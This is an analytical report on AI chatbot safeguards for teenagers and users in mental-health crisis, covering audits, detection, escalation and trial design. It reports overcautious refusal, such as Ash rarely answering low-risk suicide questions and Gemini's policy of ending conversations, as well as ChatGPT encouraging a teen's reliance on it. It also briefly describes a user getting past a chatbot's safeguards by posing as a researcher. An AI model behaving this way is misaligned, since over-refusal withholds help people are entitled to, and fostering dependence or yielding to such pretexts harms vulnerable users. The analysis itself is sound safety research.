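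A company that builds a product for a known audience doesn't have to guess who its users are. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, has tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers. When testers explicitly disclosed a crisis, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. But knowing the audience doesn't guarantee a safe product. In *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media rated one of the most popular AI therapy apps that teenagers can download "unacceptable".

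### Do the teen protections work?

The most thorough outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched and half after. They found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit romantic and sexual role play, but rated it an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

The testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and spent seven days writing about locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but age prediction never moved any of the accounts into the teen version. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly assume that the teen protections were on. The test doesn't give an error rate, because it covered only a few accounts for a week, and the system may need longer to change its estimate.

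Parental alerts also performed badly. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Two accounts they had used for weeks produced four alerts in total. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

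That inference is shaky. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, but the published results do not include how many. OpenAI also disputes the findings and told reporters that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Still, OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after the testers had run into it, so parents who linked an account during a crisis before then would have had no reason to expect a delay.

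The testers also measured how often ChatGPT pointed a 13-year-old to help. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that it should do so in response to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts.

| ChatGPT's reply included | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
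| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression alone and rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol. The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one 27 times.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so these figures do not show that the teen settings made ChatGPT worse. Common Sense Media acknowledges this, and says it did not calculate how well its testers agreed. Its headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made, does not count advice to talk to a trusted adult. For a 13-year-old, a parent or teacher may be more useful than a hotline, and ChatGPT suggested talking to a trusted adult more often after the launch. According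 to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from makers of the products it rates, but says it alone controls the results.

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not present itself as a teenager's friend, but its replies on this subject barely changed after the launch. In both rounds, when a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This finding is less dramatic but may matter more for selective prevention. The testers also found no difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, although 17-year-olds are closer in age to adults than to 13-year-olds.

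### Layers instead of labels

Some ethicists think sorting users into vulnerable groups is the wrong approach. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) consider chatbots that remember users and speak to them in a caring voice. They reject two common policies: restricting such conversations for everyone, and restricting them for a list of vulnerable groups.

They argue against restricting everyone because the harm seldom comes from a single sentence. It builds up through many small affirmations, which a ban on warm phrases would not prevent. Such a ban would also take support away from people who benefit from it and push some of them towards less regulated chatbots.

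Xu and colleagues argue that no list of vulnerable groups is complete. A list that starts with minors and the elderly would also have to include the bereaved, carers, refugees, people with disabilities and many others. The groups also overlap. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for old, ill and isolated people conflict, a company has to apply either the strictest rule or whichever one the system checks first. A list would also miss someone who was fine in January but may be vulnerable by March after a divorce or a lost job.

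Here they draw on the philosopher Florencia Luna, who wrote in 2009 about rules that protect vulnerable people in medical research. Luna proposed thinking in "layers, not labels". In her account, a person is vulnerable to something in particular, under certain conditions, and each such layer can come and go. A widow may be easy to exploit emotionally but still judge investments well. Labelling her "elderly" hides this difference and makes others more likely to overrule her in both areas.

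Xu and colleagues would therefore have a chatbot respond to "vulnerability situations". A situation combines the user's state, the subject of the conversation, the relationship that is forming and features of the product, such as its memory. They describe five kinds, which can overlap:

- physical, when someone's body or life is at risk;
- emotional, when someone is struggling to cope with their feelings;
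- cognitive, when the chatbot may mislead someone or confirm a false belief;
- autonomy, when someone's decisions may stop being their own;
- relational, when someone is becoming attached to the chatbot.

Group membership still counts, but only as a "prior", a reason to be somewhat more careful before there is any evidence from the conversation. With a detector of 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, for example, doubling the starting risk from 0.15% to 0.3% would raise a flagged user's chance of being in danger from about 12% to about 21%. Evidence from the conversation changes the estimate much more than group membership does.

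The strongest case for using group membership is the one Xu and colleagues make about minors. They worry mainly that thousands of ordinary, pleasant conversations will teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it. None of these conversations would contain a warning sign, so the chatbot would have only the child's age to go on.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They reject "gating", which means triggering protection by group membership alone. But if a child's conversations contain no sign of danger, any protection against this risk has to depend on age alone. A rule that ChatGPT must not claim to have feelings for under-18s is therefore a gate, and seems a sensible one. It would be better to distinguish gates that burden users little, such as this rule, from gates that shut people out of something they need.

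### Can an assistant read a situation instead?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do what their approach requires, such as recognising situations and stepping in gently as an attachment forms. The evidence supports their caution. In SIM-VAIL, doctors often disagreed about how unsafe the same exchange was, although they read it without the rest of the conversation. In the tests by Kempermann and colleagues, five facts about a vulnerable client were not enough to make the advice fully safe. ChatGPT gave crisis resources to almost everyone who asked about ADHD.

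Looking for vulnerable situations can also invade privacy more than checking ages does. An age check may require a selfie, but it happens once. A chatbot that looks for vulnerable situations has to examine every conversation, including those of people who are fine. Xu and colleagues want it to infer no more than it needs and to let its assessments expire when the situation ends. But they also say that a growing attachment is visible only across many conversations. Such a pattern is hard to detect without keeping earlier assessments, and keeping them creates the kind of lasting record they oppose. They do not explain how to resolve this conflict.

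The risk of stigma depends on the group. An adult mistaken for a 16-year-old would be irritated but not very ashamed, and could correct the mistake. A standing label for psychosis would be much worse. Suppose a user mentions that she has schizophrenia and then finds that the assistant is more guarded with her about everything, including recipes. She would learn not to mention it, and the assistant would lose information that might help it keep her safe. Earlier research on labelling suggests that the harm would grow if other people could see the label. Assessing each situation avoids much of this harm, but users can't dispute an assessment they never learn about, and Xu and colleagues say they should be able to.

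Users can also get around both approaches. Teenagers can register as adults, and they can change their device's time zone to use ChatGPT during hours a parent has blocked. Adults have little reason to pose as children, so an assistant can usually trust someone who claims to be 14 but not someone who claims to be 19. Signs within a conversation are no harder to manipulate. One tester described several symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget them. ChatGPT removed them from its memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult.

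Minors are an unusually good candidate for selective protection. Many of them state their real age, a mistake is fairly easy to reverse, and some of the measures would barely inconvenience a wrongly flagged adult. Few other groups have all these advantages. An assistant could guess that someone is old, lonely or depressed, but it would often be wrong, and the person might reasonably resent special treatment even if the guess was right.

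It may be better to let adults with a diagnosis choose how an assistant treats them. Someone with OCD could tell it not to answer the same request for reassurance twice, and someone who has had an eating disorder could ask it never to mention calories. The assistant would not have to guess, and the user could change the instruction at any time. No trial seems to have tested this approach. It would probably work least well for mania, because people in a manic state often feel better than ever and might cancel the instruction just when they need it.

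## What should change when a user shows signs of danger?

A sign of danger raises the chance that a user is at risk, so it can justify measures too intrusive to use with everyone. The company has to detect the sign, the assistant has to respond to it, and in serious cases someone has to bring in another person. Detection has improved a great deal, but there is much less evidence that the assistant's response or the involvement of another person helps.

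### Detecting the signs

The simplest filter reads one message at a time. In their primer for the Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz report that all the companies they compared had at least this kind of filter. It can catch a plain statement of wanting to die, but many people express suicidal thoughts less directly, for example by writing that they are a burden or feel cut off from everyone. The filter is also easy to get around. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a man who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by posing as a student doing research.

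Other signs build up over a conversation. A question that seems ordinary can be a sign of danger when the user has spent the past hour expressing despair. Safeguards also tend to weaken as a conversation gets longer. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new training had improved ChatGPT's rate of safe replies in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. It did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%.

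A detector can also use a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT does this with safety summaries, which OpenAI says it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the summaries improved safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The best predictor of suicide is a past attempt, which an assistant can take into account only if the user has mentioned it.

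Outside tests also show progress. In August 2026 the AI research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 AI model versions, based on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, and they guided users towards human support more often than older models did. They did worse when a user presented a crisis as a practical task, and some still helped with creative writing whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) notes that other research has also found chatbots getting better at detecting overt signs but struggling with subtle ones over longer periods.

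According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, companies have not extended their improved protections around suicide to most other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder.

### An audit of real conversations

Most tests of detection use simulated users, but *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. All the users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

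Ash's chatbot is trained to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to suggest crisis services. A separate classifier also checks everything the user writes. Its first stage flags possible signs of risk, and a slower language model then reviews them. If the model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

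For the audit, another language model, the "judge", read each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not. They found 80 in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts or mentioned self-harm. The chatbot suggested crisis services in 77 of these without prompting from the classifier. It did not do so in the other three, which were about self-harm.

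The classifier had picked up 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all of those were real cases, it would have caught only 85% of the 536, so the second layer mattered.

To check the judge, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing its labels. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six and five others, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. But with only six cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 54%. These figures describe the judge used in the audit, not the classifier that protects users.

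Ash suggested crisis services in all six cases, and Stamatis and colleagues conclude that it fails to do so in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of conversations contained any sign of risk, so failing in 0.5% of all conversations would mean missing half of the people who needed help.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for a general-purpose assistant. About 55% of the judge's flags in the sample were correct. If only 0.15% of conversations contained signs of risk, about 15% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

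The audit counted a conversation as a failure if the user got no crisis resources, whether or not the conversation helped them. In one of the three failures, the user wrote afterwards that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away.

### When clinicians follow up

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested what happens when a person responds to every alert. Their participants were American adults recruited online who used a mental health chatbot called Sona. In the first phase, clinicians received an alert if someone's answers to a depression questionnaire reported any thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. The second phase recruited people with at least mild depression or anxiety, and a language model also checked their conversations for signs of suicidal thinking.

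Clinicians tried to contact each person, on average 11 to 12 minutes after the alert. They asked four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If any answer was yes, they asked a fifth about thoughts of suicide at that moment.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 | 73 |
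| Completed assessments | 22 | 71 |
| No recent suicidal thoughts or past attempt | 15 | 30 |
| Recent thoughts or a past attempt, but no thoughts of suicide at that moment | 7 | 40 |
| Thoughts of suicide at that moment | 0 | 1 |

The clinicians never reached more than half of the people with alerts, even after they added text messages in the second phase. Of the 99 people they could not reach in that phase, 55 kept talking to Sona, so the chatbot was the only part of the system still in contact with them.

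Many of the alerts also appeared to be false alarms. In the second phase, clinicians found no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt in 42% of assessments. Some people may have told a stranger on the phone less than they told the app. Others may have had a passing thought that was gone by the call.

On a separate set of test dialogues, the language model flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 without any. But Glasner and colleagues left out borderline dialogues, which are the hardest to judge. Nobody knows how many real conversations the model missed. It also read each conversation only after it had ended, so it could not have changed what the chatbot said.

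Fifteen people made safety plans with the clinicians. One person described concrete plans for suicide, and the clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them. The service sent local police, who spoke to the person and did not take them to hospital. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the calls prevented any harm.

In interviews, seven people the clinicians had contacted were mostly positive, but several were surprised that anyone had called, including some who remembered the app's warning that someone might.

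A company with a billion users would struggle to copy this approach. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If a clinician spent 20 minutes on each person, that would take more than 11,000 full-time staff. Such a company would have to reserve human follow-up for a small share of the cases it flags, or let users choose someone to contact in advance.

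### Stopping or staying in the conversation

Saltz and Leibowicz found that companies mostly agreed on giving users crisis resources but disagreed about what else an assistant should do. In February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was the clearest example of ending the conversation. If a filter judged that a prompt was very likely to be about suicide or self-harm, Gemini would show crisis resources and not continue. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep talking with the user, respond with empathy, suggest calming exercises and point to professional help. Anthropic showed a helpline banner while Claude continued the conversation, and tested whether Claude agreed with users' hopeless thoughts.

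This contrast has since become less clear. In the September 2026 tests by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash also stayed in the conversation, and it recommended outside help far more persistently than Claude Opus 5.5. These tests left out the consumer apps' extra safeguards, so the Gemini app may still stop some conversations. Transluce, which had access to both, found that apart from helpline banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps.

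OpenAI has also added safety summaries and Trusted Contact since February. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reported in November that Google appeared to be building alerts for parents, which Gemini did not yet have. The latest public information on the other companies seems to be from February, when Meta left it largely to developers using its models to decide what to block, xAI reportedly gave crisis resources inconsistently, and DeepSeek had no public policy on self-harm.

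No trial has compared ending the conversation with continuing it when a user shows signs of danger. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending it and displaying a helpline number may not be adequate support by clinical standards, because how someone makes a referral matters as much as the referral itself.

But staying in the conversation can also fail. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. The chat log runs to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US national helpline, but it is unclear whether she called. Neither her therapist nor her family knew that she was suicidal. Her mother believes that ChatGPT kept her from opening up to other people. This can't be verified, and she was using an older version, but the case shows how an assistant can stay in a conversation for months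 without anyone else finding out.

An assistant can also avoid the subject without ending the conversation. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and several general-purpose models. Three versions of GPT-5 always answered directly on the questions clinicians considered least risky, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Ash was much less likely to produce harmful content about suicide, but that much caution would be over-refusal in a general-purpose assistant, because the person asking may be a student or a worried parent.

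### What clinicians and volunteers do

Human helpers have several methods for moving someone from disclosure to help. The simplest is question, persuade, refer (QPR), which ordinary people can learn. The helper asks directly about suicidal thoughts, persuades the person to accept help and refers them to it. Someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might play this role instead of trying to be emergency services.

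The evidence that QPR training saves lives is weak. In SEYLE, the European school trial, training staff in a version of QPR did not significantly reduce pupils' suicide attempts compared with posters. But having a chatbot use the method in every conversation is different from training teachers, because a chatbot responds to people who have already said something, whereas a teacher may never notice the pupil who needs help.

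In safety planning, a clinician and a patient write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps for making their surroundings safer. In a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues, 3.0% of patients showed suicidal behaviour within six months at US veterans' emergency departments that used safety planning and follow-up phone calls, compared with 5.3% at similar departments that did not. The study did not assign patients or hospitals at random, and the phone calls may have produced some of the benefit. A 2021 meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues also found less suicidal behaviour after this kind of planning, but no clear effect on suicidal thoughts.

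In a "warm" handover, the helper connects the person directly to the next source of care, for example by staying on the line until someone answers. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handovers worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. This is indirect evidence about people in a suicidal crisis, but it fits the common-sense view that calling a stranger alone is the hardest part.

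Chatbots carry out the "refer" step of QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) much more readily than the "persuade" step, and they seldom ask reluctant users what is stopping them from getting help. Asking could also lead to a better referral. A user afraid of phone calls could text a helpline, and a user afraid of the police needs to know how a particular helpline handles emergencies.

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave an open model instructions based on QPR, safety planning and similar methods. They told it to decline dangerous requests kindly, suggest a small step the user could take, offer sources of help and end with something hopeful. An AI judge rated the model's refusals 28% higher than those it wrote with only a minimal instruction. The ratings depended partly on features the instructions required, such as outside resources, so the improvement mainly confirms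 that the model followed the instructions.

Barmina and colleagues also trained the model on thousands of examples. It then almost always refused and gave a referral, but its replies were less relevant to the user, probably because they had built all the examples from just 14 handwritten responses. An assistant that learns a script may fail to persuade people, because persuasion depends on what each person has said.

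### When the user speaks instead of typing

Someone who is hurt may be unable to type. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether four assistants protect people equally well in speech and in text. The user described a quarrel over a borrowed item that turned physical and ended with a fall down the stairs and a bump on the head. In July 2026, they presented this story to each assistant 30 times in each format. UK guidance on head injuries supports advising such a person to seek medical care.

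| Assistant | Advised medical care: text | Advised medical care: voice | Asked about safety or injuries: text | Asked about safety or injuries: voice | Median words: text | Median words: voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 28 | 8 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 4 | 15 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 388 | 42 |

Lee and colleagues argue that shorter replies do not fully explain the missing medical advice, because GPT's spoken and written replies were about equally long. But GPT's spoken replies varied a lot in length, and the nine without the advice had a median of only 26 words. Gemini supports their argument better. When they sent the recordings to a Gemini model through the developer interface, its replies were as short as in the voice app, yet all 30 included the advice, although this was a different version of the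 model.

The test used one story and looked only at the first reply. In a spoken conversation, an assistant may reasonably ask about the injury first and recommend a doctor in its next turn. This could excuse some of Claude's replies, since Claude often asked about safety. It excuses Grok less, because Grok seldom asked and recommended a doctor only a third of the time. A user with a head injury may not stay for a second reply, so the first one should include the recommendation.

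### Handing over to another person

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, is ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a warm handover for adults. The contact has to accept the invitation within a week, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with a link to expert advice on talking to someone in distress.

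This design gives the user a chance to make contact first and avoids a surprise like the one Sona's participants described. But an hour is a long time in a crisis that can change within minutes, so the assistant still has to respond well while the reviewers work.

Setting up the feature is easy for someone who is calm and knows where to look. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that the steps were simple but might have been harder if she had been very upset. People in her organisation's support groups, many of whom have survived suicide attempts, had asked for a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

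Finding out about Trusted Contact is harder. When an NPR producer asked ChatGPT about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and didn't confirm that the feature existed until NPR's reporter insisted. Trusted Contact did not work in voice mode at the time. For typed conversations, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts. That is late, because the feature works only after another person has accepted an invitation.

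The law requires much less than this. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Some general-purpose assistants may fit that definition. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a helpline. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

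A banner with a phone number would satisfy the referral requirement. The law doesn't require operators to find out whether anyone called. The annual count could be misleading, because a company that shows the banner after every sad remark would report more referrals than one that shows it only when needed.

### Fear of forced help

Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear that disclosure will bring the police or an unwanted hospital stay. Saltz and Leibowicz found no company that reported users to law enforcement for self-harm alone. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not report these cases because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

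Alerting a friend is much milder, but it may also make people more guarded. Sona told participants before the questionnaire that worrying answers could lead to a phone call. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have under-reported their thoughts for this reason, and that some who did not answer the phone may have been avoiding the clinicians.

Suppose 100 suicidal people would normally confide in a chatbot, and clinicians can reach 42% of those who do. If the prospect of a clinician's call makes 20 of them keep quiet, clinicians will reach about 34 people instead of 42. The 20 who keep quiet will also miss any help the chatbot itself could have given. Calling people might still be worthwhile if the calls are very effective, but nobody has measured how well the calls work or how many people they would deter from confiding.

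A company can reduce this fear and still involve human help by explaining what triggers an alert, who will read the conversation and what the contact will learn. It can also let users talk about suicidal thoughts without alerting anyone unless the danger is serious. Users might disclose more for a while if the company hides these rules, but the first unexpected call could destroy their trust.

### Danger to other people

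Companies already treat threats to others differently from risks to the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to law enforcement if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. The user may object to the referral, but the person in danger has no say in the conversation.

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a New York University proposal for when companies should escalate conversations. Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after a human had reviewed them. They would use their own judgement about content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users in crisis to 988. They would have to publish and follow an escalation policy, but would have no general duty to monitor conversations.

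These conditions are strict with good reason, since novelists, angry ex-partners and people with intrusive thoughts all write about violence. But the conditions also leave out people who are drifting towards violence. Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected* (2026) describes a plan for such users by ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that already directs users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to helplines. In April, ThroughLine and the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism, were discussing a system that would combine a specialised chatbot with referrals to human support. The developers had not decided when to alert the authorities.

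The argument for this approach is that banning someone may push them to a less regulated platform. A ban can also leave a danger unreported. OpenAI came under pressure in Canada after reports that it had banned the person who carried out a deadly attack without telling officials. There is no evidence yet that the proposed system would work.

### A graded response

The scheme below is an inference from this evidence and from Gordon's principle that a measure with real drawbacks needs a stronger reason. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It covers only danger to the user.

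| Evidence | What the assistant or company could do | When to ease off |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous sign, such as a hopeless remark | Answer the question and ask once how the user is doing | When the user gives an ordinary explanation |
| A clear statement of suicidal thoughts | Ask directly about safety, keep talking, offer a choice of human help and leave out dangerous details | When the user says they are safe and wants to talk about something else |
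| A plan, or an intention to act soon | Focus on staying safe now, ask what makes it hard to call someone, and explain that a reviewer may alert a nominated contact | When the user is with someone who can help, or the immediate danger has passed |
| The same signs, confirmed by a trained reviewer | Notify the nominated contact | When the contact or a professional has taken over |

The Sona study gives a rough idea of why the steps matter. In the second phase, 41 of 71 assessments found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but only one found suicidal thoughts at that moment. An alert was therefore more likely than not to identify someone who might benefit from a phone call, but the odds that the person was in acute danger were only 1 to 70, so the same alert can justify a call and still be far too weak to justify sending the police.

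Relaxing precautions when signs of danger pass is as important as adding them when signs appear, because people can move into and out of a crisis within one conversation. An assistant that keeps asking about suicide through ten messages about medieval history is no longer responding to the evidence. Ash's five-turn limit and the expiry of OpenAI's safety summaries are two ways to prevent this, though neither company has shown that its limit is the right length.

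The protections can end at different times. Repeated questions are a burden, so the assistant can drop them soon after the user says they are safe. Leaving out dangerous details inconveniences the user little, so the assistant can keep doing it for longer. This also helps if someone tries to get those details by claiming they were joking.

The hardest part is deciding whether the danger has passed. Sona's instructions list sudden calm after depression as a possible warning sign, because a person may feel relieved after deciding to die. An assistant can't reliably tell this relief from real improvement. It could ask once what has changed, then accept a believable answer.

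## How would a developer find out that its safeguards do harm?

The surest way to find out is to compare people who got a safeguard with similar people who did not, and to learn what happened to both groups after the chat. Testing the assistant's replies is easier, but a reply can look right to an expert and still leave people worse off.

A trial in four US health systems found harm from a measure that seemed gentle and sensible. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) covered 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. They offered the first group online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, including mindfulness and slow breathing. They offered the second care management, in which staff contacted patients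 and followed up on their care. The third continued with usual care.

Over the next 18 months, 206 people in the skills group harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 162 in a usual-care group of almost the same size. The risk was 29% higher with the skills training (confidence interval 2% to 64%), while care management made no clear difference. Chance may explain part of the increase, because the interval only just excludes zero and the rise in severe self-harm was not statistically significant.

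Assistants suggest similar exercises. OpenAI included slow breathing in a sample reply published in 2025 to show how ChatGPT's answers had improved. One suggestion in a chat is far less intensive than a programme lasting up to a year, so it may not cause the same harm. But without the usual-care group, the trial's staff would have seen 206 cases among people they already knew to be at high risk, and would have had no reason to suspect the training.

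### Naming the harms in advance

Drug companies have to list the side effects they expect, but people who design behavioural programmes seldom do. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of trial plans in which only 15% listed expected harms. Another 10% did not record harms, on the grounds that the programme was behavioural and nobody expected it to cause any.

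Papaioannou and colleagues define harm as an event or unintended consequence that the programme or the research could plausibly have caused, and that concerns the participant or another relevant person. This definition is wider than the usual medical one and would include a teenager running away during a trial of family therapy, or a parent getting a false alert at midnight about a child. They recommend using the dark logic method to list possible harms, and asking the people affected what they would count as harm.

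A symptom questionnaire would not detect some of these harms. In interviews at four schools in south Wales, pupils chosen for a group on social and emotional skills thought being chosen meant their teachers "hated them more". Other pupils gained status among their friends from being in the group, which could make them take it less seriously.

*Research recommendations for assessing potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) calls on researchers to report every kind of negative effect openly. *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions* (Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews, 2025) sets out five changes to how researchers run school trials, each of which has a rough equivalent for an assistant.

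| Recommendation for school trials | Possible practice for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Recruit larger, more varied samples, and measure symptoms at least twice before the programme and twice after it | Survey volunteers for some weeks before a safeguard changes and for months afterwards, so that ordinary ups and downs do not look like its effect |
| Include enough people to study secondary outcomes and differences between pupils | Decide beforehand which groups to report separately, such as teenagers, and make the trial large enough for them |
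| Find out which part of the programme has which effect | Vary the helpline number, the question about safety and the refusal separately |
| Interview pupils about what they found helpful or unpleasant | Interview users, including some who stopped using the assistant |
| Add a questionnaire about negative experiences | Ask whether a reply made the user feel judged, dismissed or less willing to confide |

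A developer would also need a list of serious events, such as suicide attempts and police visits that follow an alert, and a way for users and families to report them. It should report both averages and the share of people in each group who deteriorated. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* suggests reporting this share, and Luettgau and colleagues did so.

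### How many people does it take?

The psychologist Pim Cuijpers pointed out in 2003 that prevention trials rarely test whether an intervention prevents a disorder. According to *Pluripotential Risk and Clinical Staging*, he explained that a trial needs a great many participants when few of them would develop the disorder without the intervention. *Preventing the onset of depressive disorders in low-and middle-income countries* adds that each participant also needs an expensive diagnostic interview.

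A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

Here *p* is the share of people who have the outcome without the new measure, and *δ* is the change the researchers want to detect. With *n* people in each group, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The 16 allows for chance differences between the groups. Even if the measure has no effect, the difference between the groups will vary, with a standard deviation of about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A result has to be 1.96 standard deviations from zero to be significant, and the true change has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger for that to happen four times out of five, which makes about 2.8 in total. Squaring 2.8 and multiplying by the 2 under the root gives roughly 16.

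Suppose a developer hopes that a new safeguard will cut the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week from 0.15% to 0.12%. Then *p* is 0.0015 and *δ* is 0.0003, so the trial needs about 266,000 people in each group. In a meta-analysis cited in *Future Proofing Study*, the median school trial had 209 participants, and INSPIRE, the larger of the two English trials, had 20,489. For an assistant with a billion users, the two groups together would make up about 0.05% of users.

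Deaths are harder to study. If 10 in 100,000 users died by suicide in a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, the company would need about four million people in each group to detect a fall of one fifth, and it would have to find out who had died. By the same rule, the American skills trial, with about 6,200 people in each group, could reliably detect only an increase in self-harm of 30% or more. If the training had raised self-harm by 15%, the researchers would probably not have noticed.

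A developer would need a far larger trial to detect harm to a small subgroup. Suppose the safeguard works as hoped overall but doubles the risk for 2% of users. In a trial with 266,000 people in each group, this subgroup would have about 16 cases with the safeguard and 8 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the developer would probably declare the safeguard a success.

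If the subgroup is 5% of users and the developer wants to detect a change from 0.15% to 0.12% within it, each group in the trial needs 5.3 million people. A developer that doesn't know which subgroup to examine may test twenty, and correcting for that many tests roughly doubles the number of people needed.

Cuijpers suggested ways to make trials smaller, including studying people who already have symptoms or several risk factors. For an assistant, this would mean randomising only users whom a detector has flagged. If 12% of them would have the outcome without the safeguard, about 2,900 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall of one fifth. But a trial of flagged users can't reveal harm to anyone else, such as unflagged users who get a worse answer about painkillers.

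### What can each kind of test show?

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Whether a fixed set of messages gets better replies after a change | How people react to the replies |
| Simulated users | Whether a safeguard holds up as a conversation develops | Whether a real person would feel helped or would leave |
| Clinician review | Whether trained people consider a reply appropriate | Whether it helped the user |
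| Staged release, in which a few users get the safeguard first | Whether complaints or serious events rise soon after the launch | Whether the safeguard caused them, unless chance decides who gets it first |
| Randomised comparison of two safeguards | Which one leads to better results | Effects that nobody measures, or in groups that are too small |
| Follow-up outside the chat | What happened to users later, including those who left | The cause, unless there is a comparison group |

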